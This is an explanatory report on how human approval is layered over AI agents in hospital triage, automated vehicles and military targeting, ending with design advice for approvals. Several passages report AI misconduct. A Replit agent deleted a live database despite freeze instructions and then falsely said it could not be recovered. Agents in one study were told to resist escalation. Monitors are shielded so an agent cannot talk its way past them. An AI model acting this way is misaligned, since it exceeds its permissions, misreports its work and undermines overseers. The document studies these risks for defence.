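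In the flood, three nurse agents might assess a man pulled from the water. Two rate him as low risk, but the third flags his confusion as a possible sign of hypothermia. That one flag is enough to escalate the case. If the physician agent then attributes the confusion to shock and refuses the case, it goes back to the nurse agents, perhaps without any human having seen it.

Agents in TAO can also request a human review, and they often did so when their confidence was high. Most requests from agents with confidence above 0.90 concerned cases the system had rated as high or critical risk. A trigger based on risk can catch confident mistakes that a check for low confidence would miss.

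Kim and colleagues compared TAO with single models and other groups of models on five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The table gives the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | TAO | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSafetyBench | Responses to unethical or unsafe medical requests | 4.85 | 4.81 |
| LLM Red-teaming | Share of appropriate answers to risky medical prompts | 64.6 | 60.6 |
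| SafetyBench | Multiple-choice questions on physical and mental health | 92.0 | 91.3 |
| Medical Triage | Choices that match a given ethical attribute | 62.0 | 57.1 |
| MM-SafetyBench | Resistance to harmful pairs of text and images | 90.3 | 89.2 |

Higher figures are better throughout. Kim and colleagues describe MedSafetyBench as a harmfulness score on which lower is safer, but they treat the highest figure as best, so they seem to have reversed the scale. TAO came first on all five benchmarks with this model, although Kim and colleagues claim only four of five overall in their abstract. Its leads were modest, and on every benchmark its margin of error overlapped with that of at least one runner-up.

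The largest gain in accuracy was on triage, where two methods tied for second place at 57.1. One gave a single model explicit safety instructions, and the other, AutoDefense, used several agents to identify harmful content. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer from several models, adds little if the models make the same mistakes. It scored 54.1, compared with 53.2 for one model with no special instructions.

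In the triage benchmark, the model must choose the action that fits a specified ethical attribute of the decision-maker when medical resources are short. TAO's score of 62.0 measures how often it followed the given ethical approach. A hospital might also care about this, but the score does not show that TAO put 62% of patients in the right order of urgency, or that it would put the sickest patient first.

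The experiments in which Kim and colleagues removed or weakened parts of the system are more useful for designing approvals. Removing the three agents on the lowest tier reduced safety the most, while removing the one agent on the top tier reduced it the least. Putting the strongest models on the lowest tier worked almost as well as using them everywhere, and better than saving them for the top. The lowest tier sees cases first, and a specialist cannot correct an error in a case that never reaches them. A hospital has the same weakness if it sends only flagged cases to its most senior doctor.

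The researchers also added agents told to underrate risks and resist escalation. Safety fell as the number of these agents grew, though TAO remained safer than two rival systems.

In a separate study with clinicians, TAO's accuracy on triage rose from 40% to 60% when it used their feedback. Kim and colleagues report that the feedback corrected initial errors without spoiling correct answers, which suggests that clinicians noticed things the agents had missed. They also report that the result exceeded average human performance. Still, the combined system was wrong in four cases out of ten, which is too often for a hospital to act on its answers without further approval.

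The tiers in TAO review answers and do not authorise actions. When the physician agent accepts a case, it agrees only to review it, and the final model's treatment recommendation is not an order. Titles such as "physician" are instructions to language models and carry no medical licence. If the emergency service ran TAO inside its triage agent, the ranking might improve, but a clinician would still have to approve it. Programming the enforcement point to accept a "specialist" agent's agreement as a human specialist's consent would be a serious error.

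### A physician who approves the advice

A different design divides the consultation between AI and physician. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes g-AMIE, a restricted version of a diagnostic system called the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer. It takes the medical history by talking to the patient but may not give individual medical advice. It leaves that to a primary care physician, who reviews the case through a screen called the clinician cockpit and authorises the decision.

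This arrangement closely matches tiered permissions, and the boundary between tiers depends on how an action affects the patient. Asking about chest pain does not commit anyone to a course of action, but telling the patient that the pain is harmless may keep them at home during a heart attack.

The physician also reviews the AI's work later, which the researchers call asynchronous oversight. A physician need not listen to every conversation and can review several cases together, which addresses the FDA's concern that people under time pressure defer to software. This suits routine appointments whose outcome isn't needed for a few hours. But a patient bleeding in an ambulance cannot wait for the next review session, so a clinician must be available immediately during the flood.

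In this design, the physician's approval depends on what the AI asked the patient. If g-AMIE never asks about a drug allergy, the notes may look complete and the physician may approve a medicine that the patient cannot take. The physician therefore needs to see gaps as well as findings, and to be able to question the patient again. The evaluation focused on the diagnoses and treatment plans after a physician had approved them, so it measured how well the AI and the physician worked together and would not justify letting the AI give the same advice alone.

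A hospital may want to reduce physician review once the AI has a good record. Suppose an agent renews repeat prescriptions at a clinic, and a physician checks the first 300 and finds no errors. If the cases are independent and alike, the clinic can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%, because an agent with a 1% error rate would complete 300 cases without a mistake only about one time in 20. If the clinic handles 10,000 renewals a year, an error rate just below 1% would still produce almost 100 errors a year.

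Whether that is acceptable depends on the drug, since wrongly renewing a mild skin cream does little harm but a wrong dose of a blood thinner can kill. The 300 checks may also have included few patients with kidney disease or several prescriptions, for whom errors are more likely. The clinic could count cases separately for each class of drug, keep checking a random sample after the threshold, and restore full review whenever the developer changes the model. A physician should continue to approve every renewal of a drug for which even one error in 100 would be too many.

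## Who authorises an automated vehicle, and who approves a single manoeuvre?

Road authorities give most of their permission before the journey, because a vehicle in traffic keeps moving while somebody decides, whereas a clinician can often pause before approving a treatment. They approve a type of vehicle or the company that runs it, and set the conditions in which the vehicle may drive itself. During the trip, someone may also help remotely with a single manoeuvre, such as getting past a closed road.

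Suppose the emergency service's ambulances drive themselves, with a medical crew on board. The vehicle agent still chooses the route, while a separate automated driving system steers and brakes.

### Who takes over when the system fails?

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. The levels differ in who drives and who must act when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can handle.

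| SAE level | Who drives | Who takes over after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | A person, with more help at each level | The same person, who must watch the road throughout |
| 3 | The system, in set conditions | A person, when the system requests it |
| 4 | The system, in set conditions | The system |
| 5 | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system |

A Level 3 car needs somebody ready at the wheel, whereas a Level 4 car can travel empty as long as it stays within set conditions, called its operational design domain. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* includes the environment, the time of day and the features of the road and its traffic in these conditions. A vehicle can therefore leave its domain without leaving its permitted area on the map, as when an ambulance designed for dry roads enters a flooded street.

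If a trip cannot or should not continue, a Level 4 system must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. California defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The system can stop without anyone's approval, so it stops by default when no approver answers.

Stopping can still cause harm. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo robotaxis stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers rang the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes. In the flood, an ambulance could meet the definition of a safe stop and then sit in rising water. The term "minimal risk condition" may overstate how safe stopping is, and a May 2026 drafting change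 to the UN rules, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), refers to a "mitigated" risk condition instead.

### Why nobody can approve each braking decision

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the remote staff who help their vehicles. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), gives average one-way signal delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. For Waymo's staff in the Philippines, the figure is 250 milliseconds.

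At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers almost 14 metres a second. A signal delay of 250 milliseconds each way would add up to 7 metres of travel. If the person approving the manoeuvre remotely took another three seconds to look and answer, the vehicle would travel nearly 50 metres in total. Hard braking on a dry road would stop it in about 14 metres.

Companies also have far too few people to approve every decision. Waymo told the senator that it has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time, for a fleet that drives more than 4 million miles a week. That is roughly 340 miles of driving for each hour an agent is on duty. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that a truck must stay safe even if its remote specialist never responds, for example by pulling off the freeway.

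In a collision in Santa Monica, a Waymo vehicle's driving system had to handle the braking alone, while a remote agent dealt with what came afterwards. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* describes a student who crossed between queuing cars into the path of the vehicle, which was travelling at 17 mph. The vehicle braked but hit her, and she then walked to the kerb. The agent, who was in Michigan, called the emergency services and later directed the vehicle to the kerb.

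A regulator must authorise braking in advance by setting limits on where, when and how fast the vehicle may drive. Within those limits, the system makes as many decisions as it needs to in traffic. The regulator has to consider the worst situation the limits would allow, because nobody will review each situation as it arises.

### Who grants the authority?

A vehicle passes the self-driving test in Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* if its designers intend it to travel autonomously in certain places and circumstances, and it can do so safely and legally. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, each authorisation must specify those places and circumstances, how to switch the feature on and off, and whether it needs a "user-in-charge".

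Under the Act, a user-in-charge is a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it. This person is generally not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives. The vehicle may issue a "transition demand", which requires the person to take over within a set time (Lewis Silkin, *Green light for self-driving cars*, 2024). A paramedic treating a patient in the back of an ambulance could not fill this role.

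Each vehicle has a named authorised self-driving entity, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. According to Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a licensed operator must also oversee any vehicle that travels without a user-in-charge. The emergency service might need such a licence, with another company responsible for the driving. However, ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect. The Act's official online text marks the whole scheme as "prospective", or not yet in force, but carries a warning that it may be out of date.

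The United Nations rules have also had more publicity than legal effect so far. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates the vote to 24 June. The regulation requires manufacturers to run a safety management system and present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

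But the vote did not bring Draft Regulation 185 into force. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the parties to the underlying agreement have six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Because it covers vehicle approval, a country that applies it will still need rules for the companies and remote staff who run the vehicles.

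California's rules are already in use, and *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) announced a major revision to them on 28 April 2026. A manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that robotaxi companies must also meet separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

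The revision lets the department withdraw authority more precisely. Under the old rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the department negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet operated by the company Cruise after its vehicles blocked emergency responders in August 2023. The department can now limit fleet size, location, speed and the weather conditions in which vehicles operate. Police can also issue a notice to the manufacturer when a vehicle breaks a traffic rule, although the committee notes that the notice carries no specified penalty.

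In California, local emergency officials can declare an area closed to automated vehicles, and manufacturers must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message. If officials had closed the valley road to automated vehicles during the flood, the remote operator's approval would not be enough to send an ambulance down it. The emergency service's table lists one approver for closed roads, but under California's rules the service would also have to check who had closed the road.

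### What can a remote assistant command?

California distinguishes between a remote assistant, who gives the vehicle information, advice or a revised goal, and a remote driver, who does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating in real time. The emergency service's remote operator is an assistant, despite the title. The companies' replies to Senator Markey show how much the role varies.

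| Company | What remote staff may do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice when a truck requests it | No control of steering, brakes or accelerator |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's own proposals | The driving system may reject, adjust or delay them |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | A special team can prompt a stopped vehicle to leave a fast lane at 2 mph; unused outside training by February 2026 |
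| Tesla | Change the path or destination, nudge the vehicle, unlock doors and reboot systems | Direct driving only as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |

May Mobility's arrangement comes closest to tiered permissions. Its vehicles act alone within pre-approved behaviour, and staff may approve a proposal that goes beyond it. Waymo adds a tier for its staff by limiting each person's account to the tools they have qualified to use. Staff cannot access the system that enforces this limit.

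Germany's 2021 changes to the Road Traffic Act created a similar role, the technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the autonomous driving function and approve manoeuvres. If a vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line to pass a fallen tree, it must propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. Even if the supervisor approves, the vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre that it detects would endanger people, and move to a minimal risk condition instead.

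Companies in the United States promise the same protection. All seven told the senator that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. A preliminary finding in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) casts doubt on this. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children. The vehicle sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the vehicle drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

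Senator Edward J. Markey's office suggests that a slow connection or an agent without an American licence may have contributed to the mistake. The board has not determined a cause, but this agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain it.

The incident also shows a limit to the vehicle's ability to refuse. A driving system can check a suggested path against its own sensors, and Waymo describes a vehicle that waited because a cyclist was about to cross the path. The system has much less basis for rejecting an answer about something it could not identify itself, and in Austin the answer to a factual question in effect gave the vehicle permission to proceed.

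The emergency service could reduce this risk by separating reports from approvals. If the remote operator reported that a road looked dry, the ambulance would still wait for explicit approval to enter it. This would add a few seconds but give the operator a second chance to notice a mistake. Outsiders do not know how often such mistakes happen, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

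### How do engineers separate functions inside the vehicle?

An automated vehicle's brakes may share computers and wiring with far less critical functions, such as the music player. ISO 26262, the international functional safety standard for road vehicles, is meant to stop faults in their electrical and electronic systems from causing harm.

Engineers first rate each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S1 to S3 for increasingly serious injuries, exposure from E1 to E4 for how often the dangerous situation arises, and controllability from C1 to C3 for how hard it is for people to avoid the harm. The standard combines the ratings in a table, which gives the same results as adding them:

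**Severity + exposure + controllability = 7 (grade A), 8 (B), 9 (C) or 10 (D)**

Grade D brings the strictest requirements. Sudden loss of braking in traffic might score 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is grade D. A total below 7, or a hazard that cannot injure anyone, such as a music player skipping a song, gets no safety grade and needs only ordinary quality management.

Removing the driver can raise a grade. Suppose a fault could kill (S3) in a very common situation (E4), but almost any driver could correct it (C1). The total is 8, or grade B. In an ambulance with nobody at the wheel, the same fault might rate C3, which raises the total to 10 and the grade to D.

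When functions with different grades share equipment, the standard requires freedom from interference, which means that a fault in a lower-graded function must not make a higher-graded one break its safety requirements. For example, a faulty music player could overwrite the braking software's memory, take up its processor time, or block or corrupt its messages. Engineers prevent this by separating memory, reserving processor time and checking messages. If they cannot show that the separation works, they have to develop the music player to the same grade as the brakes.

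This protects well against a component that breaks, but much less well against one that works normally and makes a bad request. Suppose the ambulance has a voice assistant, based on a language model, that can ask the driving system to pull over or change destination. A paramedic on the phone mentions another hospital, and the assistant mistakes this for an instruction. Its message reaches the driving system on time, undamaged and in the right format. Nothing has interfered with the brakes, but nobody with the right to choose the hospital has agreed to the change.

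A deliberate attack raises a similar problem. In 2015, researchers reached a Jeep Cherokee's controls through its entertainment system. The California DMV requires a manufacturer's safety case to cover more than functional safety for this kind of reason. It must also include evidence on cybersecurity, the safety of the AI and whether the intended function is itself safe.

Even a complete safety case might miss the risk of an ambulance going to the wrong hospital. California's definition of the driving task excludes choosing destinations and waypoints, so an assistant can redirect an ambulance without doing any driving under that definition. The driving system could then obey every traffic rule and still deliver a patient with a head injury to a hospital that has no neurosurgeon. A grade based on the hazards of a malfunction barely reflects this risk, because the error can happen when everything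 in the vehicle is working correctly.

The service therefore needs permissions for the assistant's requests as well as grades for the vehicle's functions. The assistant could read out the arrival time without approval, but would need a clinician's approval to change the destination with a patient on board. The enforcement point would apply that rule and block any request from the assistant to control the brakes or steering.

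## How is authority over the use of force divided in defence?

Armed forces divide authority over force much as road authorities divide authority over driving. Officials approve a type of weapon before anyone uses it, and a commander later decides whether to use it in a particular place. American policy covers weapon approval in detail but covers software that recommends targets in much less detail, although that software can influence the result as much.

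### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator supervises it and can call off an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected.

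A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selects the specific target or group of targets, and autonomous if the weapon makes that selection itself. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. If an operator fires a missile at one tank and the missile steers itself there, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends a drone to search a valley and destroy any tank of a certain model, the drone is autonomous because it selects which tanks to attack.

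A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot. The only decision the operator has to make is which targets to engage.

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed aircraft and vehicles, or systems that are not weapons. It would therefore not cover the surveillance flight in the flood if the aircraft were unarmed, and the officer's authority to approve the flight would have to come from other rules.

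### Who approves a new weapon?

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding (being made available for operational use). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

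Before development, the officials check that the design lets the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must also keep to the time and area its operators intend. If it can't, it must end the attack or get the operator's input before continuing. Before fielding, they check that there is evidence from realistic tests, that operators are trained, that the legal review is complete and that arrangements are in place to monitor the weapon in use.

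A later version needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from what the officials approved. A developer can retrain an AI model without touching the hardware, and somebody then has to judge whether the change is substantial.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks by hitting equipment rather than people
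- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by hitting equipment
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming a drone's radio

Exempt weapons still go through ordinary acquisition approvals, tests and legal reviews. In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the directive's reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review requirements. The waiver clause sets no time limit. A legislative provision in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would add to federal law a duty to give notice of such waivers.

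The military service or agency that wants a weapon is responsible for submitting it for review, so it has a large say in whether one happens. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks and asked for more clarity about who decides that a weapon needs review. It also cited a 2019 congressional research report, according to which no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review under the original 2012 directive. Officials may have reviewed some in secret, but outsiders cannot tell whether the process stops bad designs.

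The 2023 text may soon change, if it has not already. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered annual reviews after that. ("Department of War" is a secondary name for the Department of Defense [Congressional Research Service, 2026].) Press coverage that autumn does not appear to have reported a new version, but one may still have been issued.

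### From an approved weapon to a strike

Approving a weapon does not authorise anyone to fire it. The directive leaves that permission to other layers of authority, including rules of engagement, which set out when the military may use force.

| Decision | Who makes it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a type of autonomous weapon | Three senior officials, unless it is exempt | Whether the finished weapon works |
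| Field the weapon | Three senior officials, unless it is exempt | When and where forces may use it |
| Set rules of engagement | Senior commanders and civilian leaders | Whether a particular target meets them |
| Strike a target | A commander or operator | Whether the information about the target was correct |

ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 changing how counter-drone weapons are approved. Lawyers should now finish reviewing a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and a service may not repeat another service's safety review unless a material change creates new risk. The department said the memo did not change existing rules on operational use. Some details may differ in the "corrected copy" that Hegseth has since issued (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth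 issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

Commanders cannot always use a weapon in a new way on their own authority. Suppose a supervised gun that shoots down incoming drones was exempt from the senior reviews because it only defends a base. The base's commander may not send it on patrol to hunt for enemy vehicles by itself unless the three officials approve the change, and the directive makes senior commanders responsible for preventing unapproved changes of this kind. Without that rule, a weapon exempted for defence could be used to attack without a senior review.

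### Software that proposes targets

The most important boundary in the directive is between weapons and everything else. A program might study aerial images and give an officer a list of possible targets. If the program is part of a weapon and an operator selects from the list, the weapon is semi-autonomous and does not need the senior reviews. If the program is a separate tool and not a weapon, the directive does not apply. In both cases, the program's output can lead to a strike without the three officials having reviewed the program.

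In an invented example, such a program examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 carry weapons. It flags nine of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50. The officer receives a list of 59 vehicles, most of them harmless, and nobody looks at the remaining 941. The officer formally approves every strike, but the program determines which vehicles the officer considers. If the officer starts to trust the list, they will approve strikes on vehicles that were flagged by mistake.

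CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain", including the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as a weapon system. This would close the gap, but it could also cover maps, databases and translation tools that contribute to a strike. A narrower test would cover only software whose output identifies a person, vehicle or building as a possible target. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) proposes updating the existing definitions, although people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

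Software outside the directive still has to comply with the law of war, and the department has general guidelines for responsible AI, though these are weaker than a required review. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from 10 AI projects, some of which identify targets. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The division that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its 10 posts. The sample was small, covering 10 of more than 300 projects, and some of the 10 were at an early stage, but the audit gives little reason to rely on the guidelines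 as a substitute for approval.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it. This criticism is fair for separate targeting software but too broad for weapons. The directive requires developers to test whether any AI in a weapon is robust, although it leaves the methods to other guidance.

The boundary is likely to matter more as the software does more. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine anticipates a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI and holds commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing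 of operations in their area. The Pentagon responded that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Even if that is true, a program can strongly influence which targets are chosen without making the final selection.

### Should a person approve each target?

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues that last-minute human approval is least reliable where the stakes are highest. In an article for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, he imagines soldiers who know only that a threat involves a white van. They would look for clues in how each van moves, when it appears and what is nearby. If those clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, he argues, a model could in principle use them too, without the soldier's stress or fatigue.

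Every method of choosing targets has to balance missed threats against attacks on the wrong people. Santoro wants military and political leaders to set that balance when they design the system. In the example of the 1,000 vehicles, a stricter setting might flag only six of the 10 armed vehicles but wrongly flag only 1% of the others. The officer's list would then shrink from 59 vehicles to 16, and the number of harmless ones on it from about 50 to about 10, but the system would miss four armed vehicles instead of one. An officer who examines one vehicle at a time cannot make that trade-off for the whole force.

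Operators in his scheme would still watch for signs that the system as a whole was going wrong, such as a drift in the pattern of attacks, and step in if it was. He considers this more realistic than asking them to second-guess individual decisions under fire.

Critics object that combat is too varied for any model to learn. Santoro replies that a situation too new for the model is probably too new for a tired operator as well. This is a good argument against trusting the operator's guess, but it does not justify trusting the model's. If neither can tell what is in a van, for example, the operator can hold fire, but a system will do so only if its designers have provided for that.

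His case also assumes that the operator knows no more than the system, which is sometimes false. An officer may have just heard by telephone that an aid group is moving patients in a white van, and the model has no access to the call. Monitoring for unusual patterns would not help either, because a single wrong strike would not show up as a pattern.

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, agrees that the usual "human in the loop" language is a poor safeguard, but he draws a different conclusion. He points out that the phrase sets no standard for what the human does, so someone who presses a button whenever a red light comes on is in the loop. His example is the Army's C-RAM guns, which shoot down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies each target, but has so little time that some observers regard the human as out of the loop.

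DiNapoli wants the department to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for developing, selecting and engaging targets. People could exercise that control at several stages, including design and testing, so he and Santoro agree that early decisions matter, but they disagree about whether good design can replace judgement about a particular target. DiNapoli believes war must remain under human command, and he cites an official at the International Committee of the Red Cross who holds that people cannot delegate decisions to kill to machines.

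In 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and 10 sailors died. Federal investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy charged the captain and a chief petty officer, but DiNapoli cites reporting that nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system had faced any known consequences. Santoro expects military law to hold engineers and buyers responsible according to their degree of fault, as it already does with soldiers, but the McCain case suggests that this would take new rules or a change in practice.

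The main objection to meaningful human control is that it is vague. If it requires time to deliberate over every target, C-RAM would fail the test and could not be used to stop incoming rockets. If decisions made months earlier are enough, Santoro's system might pass. DiNapoli also believes the department already applies the standard in effect, though in a disjointed way, which suggests adopting it would change little in some areas. It would make more difference in target development, where he finds a gap in the rules.

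Burak Oktenli, who researches the governance of autonomous systems, argues in another article for the Modern War Institute that the directive requires human judgement but supplies no mechanism to ensure that anyone exercises it before the weapon acts. He proposes an enforcement point outside the AI, so that an attacker who deceives the model cannot also expand its authority. An AI system could gather more sensor data by itself, but a munition approaching a target near protected civilian buildings would wait for a person's authorisation and abort if no answer came in time.

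This tiered approach resolves much of the disagreement. When people have time to gather information the system lacks, they should approve each strike. When they don't, as with incoming rockets, they have to set the limits in advance, and aborting is no longer the safe default. The directive's exemption for defending bases and crewed vehicles reflects this, since it covers only supervised weapons that target equipment.

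Oktenli warns that a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm. Careful approval of each step may not prevent this, because an officer who approves a surveillance flight, a closer look and a change of position may never have considered the strike those steps make possible.

### Can a supplier refuse?

A company that sells AI to an armed force can set terms of use that are stricter than the military's own rules, but those terms cannot authorise a strike that the military forbids.

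Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, clashed with the Pentagon over limits of this kind. NDTV reports that its tools run on the Pentagon's classified networks and supported operations in Iran. Anthropic insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon blacklisted the company. A US appeals court has upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline from about 1 October on the page of C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

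The White House has also moved against supplier limits in general. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts, where the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is somewhat narrower. It clearly covers a supplier that could switch off a model during an operation, but its effect on a written restriction that the supplier cannot enforce is less certain.

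The government has a reasonable case against a remote off switch. A company, unlike a military commander, does not answer to elected leaders, and forces could be in danger if a tool stopped working in battle. But the supplier may know more than anyone else about how its model fails, so officials who approve a weapon should want any warning that the model is unreliable, even if they reject the supplier's terms.

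### International limits and nuclear weapons

International law is unlikely to replace these national layers soon. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported that a growing number of states and campaign groups were still seeking to regulate or ban lethal autonomous weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also called for a ban. The United States supports a 2023 political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which Oktenli describes as repeating the US commitment to human judgement.

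The strongest American commitment concerned nuclear weapons. DiNapoli quotes a 2024 White House framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the ban to warning and analysis software, a kind that the weapons directive can miss.

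That commitment may no longer be in force. The June 2026 memorandum rescinded the previous administration's national security memorandum on AI, along with "associated guidance", which probably includes the framework. The new memorandum's public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it calls for a classified annex. Other protections remain possible, such as requiring two people to act together before a launch, but both could be relying on the same false warning from an AI system.

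## When does asking a person first prevent harm?

Asking a person first prevents harm only if that person can recognise a bad request and still has time to stop it. A dispatcher who has already approved 199 requests in one shift may approve the next without reading it.

### What does an approver need?

Suppose the vehicle agent wants to send an ambulance into a closed road. The remote operator needs six things to make a sound decision:

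- **The exact effect:** which ambulance will enter which road, and when.
- **The current state:** how deep the water is now, and who closed the road.
- **The reason:** which patient needs the journey, and how much longer the open route would take.
- **The data involved:** where the depth reading came from, and what patient information the request discloses.
- **Enough time:** at least long enough to look at a camera or ring the crew.
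- **The power to refuse:** a "no" that holds, so that the agent cannot simply ask a colleague instead.

Amazon Web Services similarly recommends in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* that a review request describe the action, its likely impact, the agent's reasoning and what the agent has done so far.

Whether the approver should see the agent's reasoning is debatable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that can replace the user's approval in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The engineers hide the agent's messages from this check so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

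People can also be persuaded. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians. Thirteen tested whether explaining the AI's advice improved clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

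The operator should see the agent's reason for a request, because a request without one is hard to judge, but the facts should come from a source other than the agent. The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* gives an example from July 2025. An agent on the programming platform Replit erased a live database of the company SaaStr, despite repeated instructions to freeze the code. Nobody had seen the exact command before it ran. The agent then falsely reported that the data could not be recovered.

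### Why should an approval cover one effect in one state?

The lecture sets out a procedure that ties an approval to a single action:

1. The agent prepares a request that lists the operation, its targets, the values, the timing and the conditions that must hold.
2. The system computes a digest, a short code that changes if any detail of the request changes.
3. A person approves that digest. The approval records who gave it, expires after a set time (15 minutes in the lecture's example) and works only once.
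4. Just before acting, the system computes the digest again and checks the conditions. If anything has changed, it stops and the agent must prepare a new request.

At 21:00 in the flood, the operator might approve one ambulance's journey down Mill Lane, provided the water stays below 15 cm. The ambulance arrives at 21:08, when the gauge reads 25 cm. The request is the same, so the digest still matches, but the condition fails and the ambulance must wait. If the agent had swapped Mill Lane for Bridge Street, the digest would not have matched, even if the water had stayed low.

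The operator has to choose the conditions carefully. A condition of "exactly 10 cm" would cancel the approval each time the water moved by a centimetre, and the operator would soon be answering the same question every few minutes.

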